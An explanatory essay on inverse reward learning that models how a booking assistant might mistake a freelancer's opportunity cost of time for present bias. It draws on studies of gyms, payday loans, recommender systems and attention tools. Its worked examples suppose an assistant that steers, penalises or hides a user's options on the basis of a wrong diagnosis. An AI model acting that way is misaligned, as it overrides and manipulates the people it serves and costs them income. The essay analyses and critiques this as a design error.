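The assistant could put big jobs at the top of his list, charge him for taking quick ones, or hide the quick ones. A recommendation he can ignore takes a few seconds of his time. If the assistant hides the quick jobs, his income falls from £50 an hour to £47.50, a loss of £100 over a 40-hour week.

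Human reviewers might not notice the problem. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had people decide which payments, at which dates, others could choose between. They often removed the impatient options, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that removing them helped. They did this even when all the payments were in the future, so immediate money could not tempt anyone. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people intervene as if to align others' choices with their own ideals. A reviewer with this habit would probably approve of the assistant's advice.

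### The £30 threshold

Whether big jobs are better for the freelancer depends on what his other work pays. If it pays w pounds an hour, quick jobs bring him (60 + w)/2 an hour overall and big jobs bring him (150 + w)/4. Moving him from quick jobs to big ones therefore changes his hourly income by

(30 − w)/4

This is a loss of £2.50 when w is £40 and a gain of £2.50 when w is £20. The sign changes at £30. His k doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects which job he would choose by himself but not how much either job earns him.

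The table compares him with his colleague from the previous section, who really does discount steeply and takes quick jobs in both seasons.

| Person and season | Hourly income from own choices | Hourly income from big jobs only | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer, busy | £50 | £47.50 | −£2.50 |
| Freelancer, slack | £42.50 | £42.50 | None |
| Colleague, busy | £50 | £47.50 | −£2.50 |
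| Colleague, slack | £40 | £42.50 | +£2.50 |

Steering helps only the colleague, and only in the slack season. In the busy season, his impatience happens to lead him to the better job, so steering hurts him as much as it hurts the freelancer, even though the assistant is right about his bias.

If the assistant knows what other work pays (w), it doesn't need to know k. It can recommend big jobs when w is below £30 and quick jobs when w is above £30, which is the best advice for both men. If it knows k but not w, it can predict what each man will do but can't tell whether to stop him.

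Suppose the assistant can't tell the seasons apart and always steers towards big jobs. If the seasons are equally long, the colleague gains nothing on average and the freelancer loses £1.25 an hour, so steering brings no average gain even when the user is known to be biased. If three-quarters of the year is slack, the colleague gains £1.25 an hour on average and the freelancer loses about 63p. Steering is then worthwhile on average if the chance that the user is like the colleague is more than one in three.

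The case for steering is weaker if the bias is mild. With the 5 percent preference for early payment from the previous section, the freelancer still chooses big jobs without steering when w is below £22.50. Steering him towards them raises his income only when w is between £22.50 and £30, and never by more than about £1.88 an hour. Above £30 it lowers his income, and the loss grows with w.

### How the mistake sustains itself

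Suppose the assistant starts by deducting a £3 penalty from the freelancer's fee every time he chooses a quick job in the busy season. He keeps choosing them, because £57 for the job and £40 for the other work still comes to £48.50 an hour, which is more than big jobs would bring. But to fit his choice of £57 over £150, the assistant's model now needs a k above 4.4 per hour instead of 3, so the penalty makes him look more impatient.

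The assistant responds by raising the charge to £6. Quick jobs now bring in only £47 an hour, so he switches to big ones. The hyperbola can explain this too if k is below 8, so it fits everything he has done with a k between 4.4 and 8. This estimate is more precise than the one before the assistant intervened.

The loss shows up only in his total income per hour, which the assistant can't measure because it doesn't record what he earns elsewhere. By most measures a designer might track, the intervention has worked. He accepts the assistant's recommendations, and his average fee per job has risen from £60 to £150. He also keeps his subscription, because if the assistant is his only source of jobs, £47.50 an hour is still better than the £40 he would earn from other work alone.

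If the assistant hides the quick jobs, it learns even less. The hyperbola and the reward-rate model both predict that he will take a big job when it is the only one on offer, so each job he takes leaves the odds between them unchanged. Even the ten slack-season choices that separated the two models in the previous section would no longer do so.

Watching for longer doesn't solve this kind of problem. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates. Suppose two options succeed 60 and 40 percent of the time, but a person overlooks half of all successes. This person will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 30 and 20 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two people apart. The bias in their model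 affects how people perceive results, not how they weigh delays, but the observer has the same difficulty separating a bias from a person's circumstances.

They also show that an observer can detect some biases by deliberately making an option fail. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for the person who overlooks half of all successes, because that person notices every failure. The test also makes people worse off while it lasts, so a system that might be wrong about a bias would have to harm some users to find out.

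Feedback loops of this kind may already affect real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote digital well-being changed what users saw. The results suggest that the recommender system learned from their responses and changed its recommendations after the campaign. The new recommendations matched users' interests better and increased engagement, which reversed the campaign's intended effect. So an algorithm can keep making poor recommendations until something changes what people see, and a short trial of an intervention can mislead people about its long-run effect.

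The freelancer could try to correct the assistant by turning down every big job, but he would then earn £40 an hour instead of £47.50. A week of this would cost him £300. Even if the assistant then started showing him quick jobs again, he would need another three weeks to make up the loss.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses a similar burden on users of recommender systems. In one example, someone wants calm music while working, but the platform profits from long sessions. If lively music keeps this person listening for 20 songs on average and calm music for 10, then in the paper's model they have to refuse more than half of the sessions that would start with lively music before calm music becomes the better choice for the platform. Many people would probably put up with the lively music instead, and the algorithm would treat their listening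 as evidence that they liked it.

### Long sessions with two meanings

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. The paper is mainly about platforms that mistake overuse for enjoyment, but its model also shows what can go wrong when a platform assumes that long sessions are a problem.

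In the model, a person watches one item after another. While the person is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and after each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Once it has gone, further items are worth nothing, but each item still has a probability p of drawing the person on to the next one. W is what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes. The average number of items is

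T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the average value of a session, for someone who chooses to start one, is

S = v/(1 − q) − W·T

This has the same form as the value of the freelancer's jobs, which was the reward minus the cost of the time.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1 for two viewers, Ana and Ben. Ana has a q of 0.8 and a p of 0, so she watches five videos on average and wants to watch all of them. Ben has a q of 0.5 and a p of 0.75. He also watches five on average, but he wants only two and is drawn into the other three. Ana's sessions are worth 10 to her and Ben's are worth 1 to him. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform can't tell such cases apart by what people do during a session. A browser plug-in meant to help users would have the same problem if it recorded only their behaviour.

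If the platform assumes everyone is like Ben and stops every session after two videos, the value of Ben's sessions rises from 1 to about 2.6, but the value of Ana's sessions falls from 10 to 3.6. The limit raises the average value only if more than about 80 percent of these users are like Ben.

The limit can also hurt Ben. Suppose he has little else to do one evening, so W is 0.2. Without the limit, his session is worth 5, because he loses very little by watching the unwanted videos. With the limit, it is worth about 4.1, because the platform sometimes cuts him off while he is still interested. He is as easily drawn in as he was when the limit helped him, but it now hurts him because his time is worth less.

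A short break after each video would work better than a limit. If the break always gave Ben a chance to stop and think, he would leave when he lost interest, and with W back at 1 his sessions would be worth 4. Ana would lose only the few seconds it took to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest breaks partly for this reason and partly because the platform could learn from how many people leave. But they warn that such conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about what a break does. Someone may leave at a break because they are tired of the videos, have remembered an appointment, or are annoyed by the interruption.

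### Gym members who choose a penalty

Designers who don't trust their own diagnosis could let people decide whether they need restraint. Economists have often taken people's willingness to accept a penalty or restriction as evidence that they have a self-control problem and know it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest.

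The members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional option can never pay more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to push oneself to exercise. When the target was 8 visits, 64 percent chose it, compared with 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16.

But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on the condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, and about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. It's hard to see how both could be part of one person's plan for self-control. The researchers ruled out the possibility that people had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention. They think many people value such contracts with a good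 deal of random error.

Carrera and colleagues also measured present bias without using the contracts. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. A person who would give up more than $8 for it probably values the incentive to exercise as well as the money. The researchers used such answers and actual attendance to estimate an average β of 0.55, a strong bias. But the people who took the contracts were no more biased than the others, and no more aware of a bias. Fewer members wanted a contract to exercise more when the researchers told them how often they had actually been to the gym and that members tend to overestimate their attendance.

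Members randomly given the 12-visit contract made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. A system that measured success by attendance would count this as helping them. In the researchers' model, though, the people who chose the contracts were worse off on average, by $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for the three targets. Many missed their target and lost the $80. Others put off exercising at first, then went too often at the end to avoid the penalty.

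These losses occurred in a group that was present-biased on average, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't fully explain them. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't justify every remedy. A fixed target is especially harsh on someone whose time unexpectedly becomes more valuable, because one busy week can cost them the whole $80.

### Payday borrowers who know what they are doing

Many people are confident that payday borrowing reflects a bias. A typical loan costs $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, and most borrowers soon take out another. Eighteen American states effectively ban such loans. Critics often argue that borrowers don't foresee how long they will stay in debt.

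Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,205 borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019 and followed their borrowing through a state database. On average, the borrowers thought they had a 70 percent chance of borrowing again within eight weeks. In the group that received no incentive to avoid borrowing, 74 percent borrowed again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, but the rest were right on average.

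The researchers also asked 103 academics, regulators and other specialists to predict this result. On average, the specialists expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4. An automated system that learned from these specialists would have made the same mistake.

The borrowers showed signs of present bias. They were willing to pay extra for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, and the researchers estimated an average β between 0.74 and 0.83. Here the specialists erred in the other direction, underestimating how many borrowers wanted help. Only 56 percent of specialists thought the average borrower would want extra motivation to avoid borrowing, while 90 percent of borrowers said they wanted at least some.

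It matters which of these problems borrowers have. People who don't expect to borrow again may take out a loan that costs far more than it is worth to them. People who know they are tempted to delay repayment can allow for the delay when they decide whether to borrow. In the researchers' simulations, borrowers with the estimated bias got 89 to 96 percent as much benefit from payday loans as borrowers with no bias would. Banning the loans made these borrowers worse off, and so did lowering the maximum loan from $500 to $400.

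Limiting how many times in a row people could borrow made them better off in some versions of the model, because it led them to repay sooner, as they had wanted to. The limit did little harm to simulated borrowers without present bias, who usually repaid quickly anyway. Like the break between videos, it therefore mostly affects the people who need it.

These results come from a model, and Allcott and colleagues list several reasons for caution. For instance, they assume that borrowers know about cheaper sources of credit, and their evidence that people learn from experience comes from comparing different borrowers rather than following the same ones over time.

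### When the bias is real

Leaving a real bias uncorrected can also be a mistake. The freelancer's colleague loses £2.50 an hour throughout the slack season, and an assistant that respected all his choices would let him keep losing it. Present bias led the gym members to ignore about $4.39 of the long-run benefit of each visit. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) warns that a personal AI system could reinforce habits its user wants to change if it treats predicted behaviour as a goal the user endorses.

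Designers who want to help someone but aren't sure the person has a bias can make their interventions easy to reverse. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) had 46 Americans use each of three versions of a mobile app for watching YouTube videos for a week. One version opened with recommendations, another with a search box, and the third let people switch between the two. The third version generally made people feel more in control and more satisfied, and helped them act in line with their goals.

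An easy switch also makes it easy to give in to temptation. Lukoff and colleagues note that stricter tools usually reduce screen time more, but that people get frustrated and stop using them. In their survey of 606 YouTube users, about half were trying to change how they used it or planned to start within a month. About a third of the goals people gave were to watch less, and about half were to watch different things. An assistant that assumed everyone wanted to cut down would therefore have misread many of the people who wanted help.

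Another way to avoid guessing is to ask people what they want before they start. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that asks what a person intends to do on a computer and follows up with a couple of questions. It then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a dismissible notification if the activity doesn't seem to match. Rest counts as an intention, so if someone plans to relax with videos, the assistant treats opening a work chat as the distraction.

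In a three-week study, 22 people used this assistant, as well as a simple reminder of their intention and a program that only logged their activity. They spent an estimated 10 percent of their time off task with the assistant and 17 percent with the reminder. A language model made these estimates by judging whether people's activity matched their intentions, much as the assistant does when it decides whether to interrupt them, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. People who learned to avoid notifications would score well even if some of the notifications were wrong. Participants also rated themselves as having kept to their intentions better with the assistant, but only by 4.44 to 4.23.

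Participants told the assistant it was wrong in 31 percent of the 161 cases where they gave feedback. The true error rate could be quite different, since they gave feedback in only 90 of 1,786 sessions. They also found the assistant more disruptive than the other two programs. Still, a wrong block can stop someone from working, which is worse than the brief distraction of a wrong notification. One person whom Choi and colleagues interviewed before building the assistant had switched off a blocking program to study, and then got distracted.

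Asking first works less well when circumstances change. An assistant that held the freelancer to a promise he made in the slack season to take big jobs would cost him £2.50 an hour in the busy season. The assistant would need to ask him again, or let him change his answer without treating the change as a lapse.

The same problem limits the commitments people choose for themselves, though these otherwise seem the most respectful way to restrain someone. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment that offered people on low incomes a savings account with regular instalments and let them choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The offer greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55 percent of the people who opened an account broke their plan and lost money. This may be because they chose penalties too small to make them keep to it.

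A small reward for each good choice carries less risk than a large penalty for missing a target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the best policy for their gym would be a subsidy of $7.54 per visit. Such payments would do far more good overall than the contracts for the same average rise in attendance. Members with no bias might go somewhat more often than is worthwhile, at the expense of whoever paid the subsidy. But a member with an unusually busy week could skip the gym and lose only the payments for the missed visits.

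## How can a reward learner allow for the cost of time?

The booking assistant misjudged the freelancer because its model left out the value of his time. Designers could change how the model represents his working day, or go further and change its assumptions about how he chooses.

### Recording how long each action takes

Most IRL methods describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the person repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Every step counts as equally long. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions can take different amounts of time. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that this model represents durations explicitly, unlike an ordinary Markov decision process.

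*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (2020) uses a semi-Markov model to study how people switch between tasks. The value of an action is its reward plus γ^t times the value of everything that follows, where t is how long the action takes. A long action therefore delays all later rewards. A learner that treats each choice as an isolated episode misses this effect.

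To model the freelancer this way, designers need to know when each job starts and ends, what it pays, and what he does and earns before the next offer. His earnings between jobs are probably the hardest to find out. Suppose the model includes the hour between jobs but assigns it no earnings. In the busy season, quick jobs then work out at £30 an hour. If the big job is worth b pounds to him, big jobs work out at b/4 pounds an hour, so his choice of quick jobs fits the model only if b is below 120. The true value is £150, and the isolated learner's estimate was at most £61.22. Including the hour removes about two-thirds of the error, but the rest remains until designers also include the £40 he earns between jobs.

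### Maximising an average

A semi-Markov model of this kind still needs a discount factor. Wu and colleagues avoid needing one by assuming that the person maximises average reward per step over an unlimited future. Their learner subtracts this average from the reward at every step, so the total subtracted is the overall rate multiplied by the time taken, as in the formula for the value of the freelancer's jobs.

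The method starts with a guess at the rewards and repeats three steps:

1. A simulated agent acts in the environment. The learner scores its actions with the guessed rewards and calculates their average.
2. The learner estimates how much better or worse than average each action turns out in the long run, and adjusts the agent to choose the better ones more often. It also favours some randomness, so that the agent's behaviour is no more predictable than it has to be.
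3. The learner compares the agent with the person. It raises the guessed reward for whatever the person does more often than the agent, and lowers it for whatever the person does less often.

This requires a record of the person's behaviour and an environment in which the agent can practise. The definition of a step also matters, because the average is wrong for the freelancer if each job and each spell of other work counts as one step.

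| Season and job | Average per step | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, quick | £50 | £50 |
| Busy, big | £95 | £47.50 |
| Slack, quick | £40 | £40 |
| Slack, big | £85 | £42.50 |

A learner that counts steps rather than hours would expect him to take big jobs all year. *Optimal Nudging* gives the semi-Markov version of the average, which divides expected total reward by expected total time. Designers could also split a big job into three one-hour steps.

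Wu and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots, and it outperformed two earlier IRL methods on four of them. They also compared inferred rewards with true ones on two control tasks, a pendulum and a spacecraft landing. Their method's rewards were closer to the true ones than those from IQ-Learn, an earlier method that they ran with a discount factor of 0.99. However, IQ-Learn also differs in other ways, such as having no separate step for updating the rewards, so the discount factor may not explain the result.

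Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the approach to large populations in which each member responds to what the others do. They explain that the mathematics is harder without discounting because errors in the estimated values need not shrink as the calculation is repeated. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 in the value of the next state causes an error of only 9 in the current one, so the estimates converge. They deal with the undiscounted case by altering the probabilities of moving between states in their calculations. In two simulations, of malware spread and consumer choice, the inferred policies closely matched the real ones, though this doesn't show that the inferred rewards are right.

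Both papers assume that the person keeps returning to the same situations whatever policy they follow, so their starting point doesn't affect the long-run average. This excludes the worker whose contract is about to end. Using a single average can also lead to wrong predictions when conditions change. If the busy and slack seasons are equally long, the freelancer averages £46.25 an hour over the year. At that rate, the big job's two extra hours cost £92.50 but bring in only £90 more, so a learner that used the yearly average would expect the freelancer to choose quick jobs in both seasons.

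### Tracking what time is worth

A learner could instead treat the opportunity cost of time as a hidden quantity that changes with the person's circumstances. It would estimate the freelancer's recent hourly earnings, multiply them by the hours each job takes, and subtract the result from the job's value. It would then infer his rewards from the choices that this adjustment doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues estimate the simulated agent's average reward from a sample of its rewards, and for a real person the learner could use recent income.

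It is hard to decide how far back the learner's average of recent earnings should go. Suppose it covers the last 40 working hours, and the slack season begins. The freelancer switches to big jobs at once, and his earnings fall from £50 an hour to £42.50. The learner will predict the switch only when its estimate drops below £45, which takes about 27 working hours. Until then, his choices will look to the learner like mistakes or a sudden gain in patience. With a shorter period, the estimate adjusts faster but is less reliable. If the learner averages over the last three hours, its estimate swings between zero and about £57 an hour within a single cycle, because he is paid only at the end of a big job.

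The freelancer's own estimate of what his time is worth may also be out of date, as in Namboodiri and colleagues' theory of how animals use their recent past. In that case, the learner needs his estimate, even if it is wrong.

A learner can't work out this hidden cost from his choices alone. If the quick job is worth £60 to him and the big one is worth £b, he takes quick jobs whenever his other work pays more than £(b − 120) an hour. Raising both b and the hourly pay for other work by £10 doesn't change any of his choices. A learner that can adjust both freely could conclude that he loves big jobs and is very busy, or that he dislikes them and has little else to do. It needs separate evidence about his circumstances, such as bank deposits, a calendar or the number of enquiries from clients.

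### Keeping several explanations open

Designers who don't know how someone chooses can give the learner several behavioural models and have it report the probability of each. For the freelancer, the models should include at least exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting, maximising reward rate, and a combination of present bias with a high cost of time. For the worker on the temporary contract, they should also include a planner who looks ahead only to the end date. The learner can take that date from her calendar instead of choosing whichever horizon fits best. Another candidate is a model of Schultheis and colleagues' investor, who doesn't know how likely everything is to end and whose choices also look hyperbolic.

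The learner should also report the rewards it infers under each explanation, because they can differ a lot. The table shows what the freelancer's 20 busy-season choices imply about the big job, if the quick job is worth £60 and the learner is given the pay for his other work.

| Explanation | Value of the big job to him |
|---|---|
| He maximises reward rate | £140 to £160 |
| He discounts hyperbolically, k = 1 per hour | £108 to £120 |
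| He discounts hyperbolically, k = 10 per hour | £135 to £169 |

All three explanations fit his choices perfectly. An assistant that had only their average could not tell that they disagree, or that it was worth waiting for the slack season before giving advice.

The right explanation may still not be on the list. Designers can reduce this risk by checking whether the leading explanation predicts his choices in new circumstances.

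Recent work has built parts of such a learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) infers one reward function shared by several people, along with a separate discount factor for each person. It shows that if the discount factors are wrong, a standard IRL method finds either no reward function that reproduces the behaviour, or exactly one (apart from an added constant), which may be false. In tests with more than two people, only a small set of discount factors could fit the behaviour, which is encouraging because wrong ones could often be ruled out.

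But their method attributes every difference between people to discounting. In one of their examples, some intensive care units take patients off ventilators sooner than others, which they interpret as a lower discount factor. Staff with other patients waiting for a ventilator would have a good reason to do the same, however much they cared about the long run.

Kim and colleagues let foresight change from moment to moment. Their model has several planners that share one reward function. Each planner counts rewards explicitly for a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another part of the model learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

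On new episodes, the model's top prediction of the next action was right 65 percent of the time for the pedestrians and 72 percent for the drivers. A standard IRL method was right 55 and 63 percent of the time. When Kim and colleagues kept the weights fixed within each episode, the figures were 62 and 68 percent, so letting the weights vary helped. A program that copied people's actions without inferring rewards did better still, at 69 and 79 percent.

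It is less clear whether the model's rewards are any better. They were strongly correlated with those from the standard method, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards. The estimated change in drivers' planning depth near another car also varied a lot when the model was retrained. The researchers suggest testing the model by putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls, as it should.

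### Learning how people plan

Designers could let the learner work out how people plan instead of giving it a list of biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that turns a map and a reward function into a plan. They first trained the network to plan as the demonstrator does, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards until its plans matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

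The demonstrators were simulated agents in small mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, some discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type had a consistent version and a version that made random errors. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues measured how much of the best possible reward an agent could collect by following the rewards the learner inferred.

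| What the learner assumed | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67% |
| The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| It knows the rewards in 7,000 of the demonstrations | 90% |
| It knows no rewards, but the demonstrator is close to optimal | 85 to 86% |
| It knows no rewards, and starts with no idea of how people plan | About zero |

So learning how the demonstrators planned worked better on average than assuming the wrong model. But the neural network was a rather poor planner. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, a learner with an exact model of planning reached 98 percent, and the network about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, designers will need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases. Planning networks have had years to improve since then, so the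 gap between the network and the exact model may now be smaller.

The near-zero score in the last row is more important here, because it didn't come from poor planning alone. The method needs either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people are nearly optimal. It also assumes that people plan in the same way in similar environments. The freelancer meets this last assumption only if the learner treats the busy and slack seasons as different environments. If the network's input includes only fees and delays, he will appear to plan in two different ways in the same situation. Shah and colleagues didn't vary what a demonstrator's time was worth outside the maze, so their results don't show how well the method would work in this case.

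### Why behaviour is not enough

The main objection to all these methods comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour. They then prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Here are four explanations of the freelancer:

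- He wants money and maximises his reward rate.
- He wants nothing at all, and his choices are fixed habits.
- He values taking quick jobs in the busy season and big jobs in the slack season for their own sake, and never thinks ahead.
- He hates money, and always carries out the plan that is worst for him.

With the details filled in, all four predict exactly the same choices in every possible situation, so no amount of observation can separate them.

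Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and the explanation based on habits contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest. The explanation that the person hates money and plans badly needs a program only a few symbols longer than the explanation that they want money and plan well, because it reverses the sign of both the rewards and the planner.

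These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how and when the person is biased.

Despite the objection, choices in the slack season can still distinguish maximising reward rate from hyperbolic discounting. But the objection shows that what the learner infers depends heavily on which candidates its designers include. By leaving out the freelancer who hates money, they make an assumption that no data could confirm.

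### What designers can add

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that designers should make such assumptions openly. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". For the freelancer, it might be enough to assume that he would rather be paid more for the same work and that he values a pound equally in both seasons. The first assumption excludes the man who hates money, and the two together exclude the man who wants nothing and the man who values each season's jobs for their own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions.

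The second assumption could be false, since the freelancer may need money more when work is slack. But the assumption is specific enough for designers to discuss and to check against his savings and bills.

Once a reward learner has the assumptions it needs, experiments can help it learn more. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses how the environment works, observes what the expert does in it, and uses those observations to choose the next environment. A booking assistant could do something similar by varying the length of the jobs it offers. But the paper assumes that the expert always follows the best policy, apart from a known kind of randomness. Its method helps the learner find the rewards, but would need to be extended to also learn how someone plans.

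A reward learner could also ask people how rational their choices are, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people can judge this reliably. They cite research in which people's judgements varied with their culture and with the order of the questions. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also tend to overlook their own biases.

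These doubts apply much less to questions about circumstances. The freelancer may not know whether he is present-biased, but he probably knows what his other work pays this week, and telling the assistant would have prevented most of its mistakes. An answer is also behaviour, so the learner still has to assume that he answers honestly, but that seems a far safer assumption than most of those it would replace.

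Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a decision is made. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which calculation she had made. But the observer would need to know what each part of the code stands for, and this is much harder to work out for a human brain.

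### An experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have fitted a discounting learner to an agent that maximises reward rate and then measured the error in the inferred rewards. The calculations about the freelancer show that the error can be large, but they cover only one man and two jobs. An experiment with simulated agents would show how often the error is large enough to matter.

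Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) provide a useful template in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They simulated 1,000 drivers who gave too much or too little attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 short drives. They recovered biases about cones more accurately than those about parked cars, because hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers attended to these cars almost regardless of their bias. Present bias could be hard to detect for the same reason when one option is much better than the other, so the experiment should include many choices between options of similar value.

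The agents would choose between jobs with known rewards and different lengths. Some would maximise reward rate, some would discount hyperbolically, some would do both, and some would give too little weight to the time between jobs. The experimenters would vary the pay for other work, the time between offers and how often the agents make random errors.

They would then give the same choices to several learners. Two would treat each choice as isolated, one using a fixed discount factor and the other fitting a hyperbola. The rest would use a semi-Markov model, an average-reward model and a mixed set of candidates. All should use the same fitting procedure, as Shah and colleagues did in their main comparison, so that only the behavioural model differs. Each learner should run once with the pay for other work and once without it.

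The most important results would be the error in the estimated value of each job, the accuracy of predictions in a season the learner hadn't seen, and the income an agent would lose by following the learner's advice. The experimenters should also record how often each learner finds present bias in agents that have none, and how often it misses real bias. As a check, they could make all the jobs equally long, which should remove most of the isolated learners' errors about agents that maximise reward rate.

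A version of the experiment with people could use short paid tasks on a screen and vary the pay for a second task between blocks. Paying participants at the end would remove most of the temptation of immediate money, and paying half of them after each task instead would bring some of it back for that half. The true rewards would be less certain than in a simulation, because some people find long tasks boring. The experimenters could estimate the effect of boredom by asking each person beforehand how much pay they would want for a long task if they had nothing else to do.
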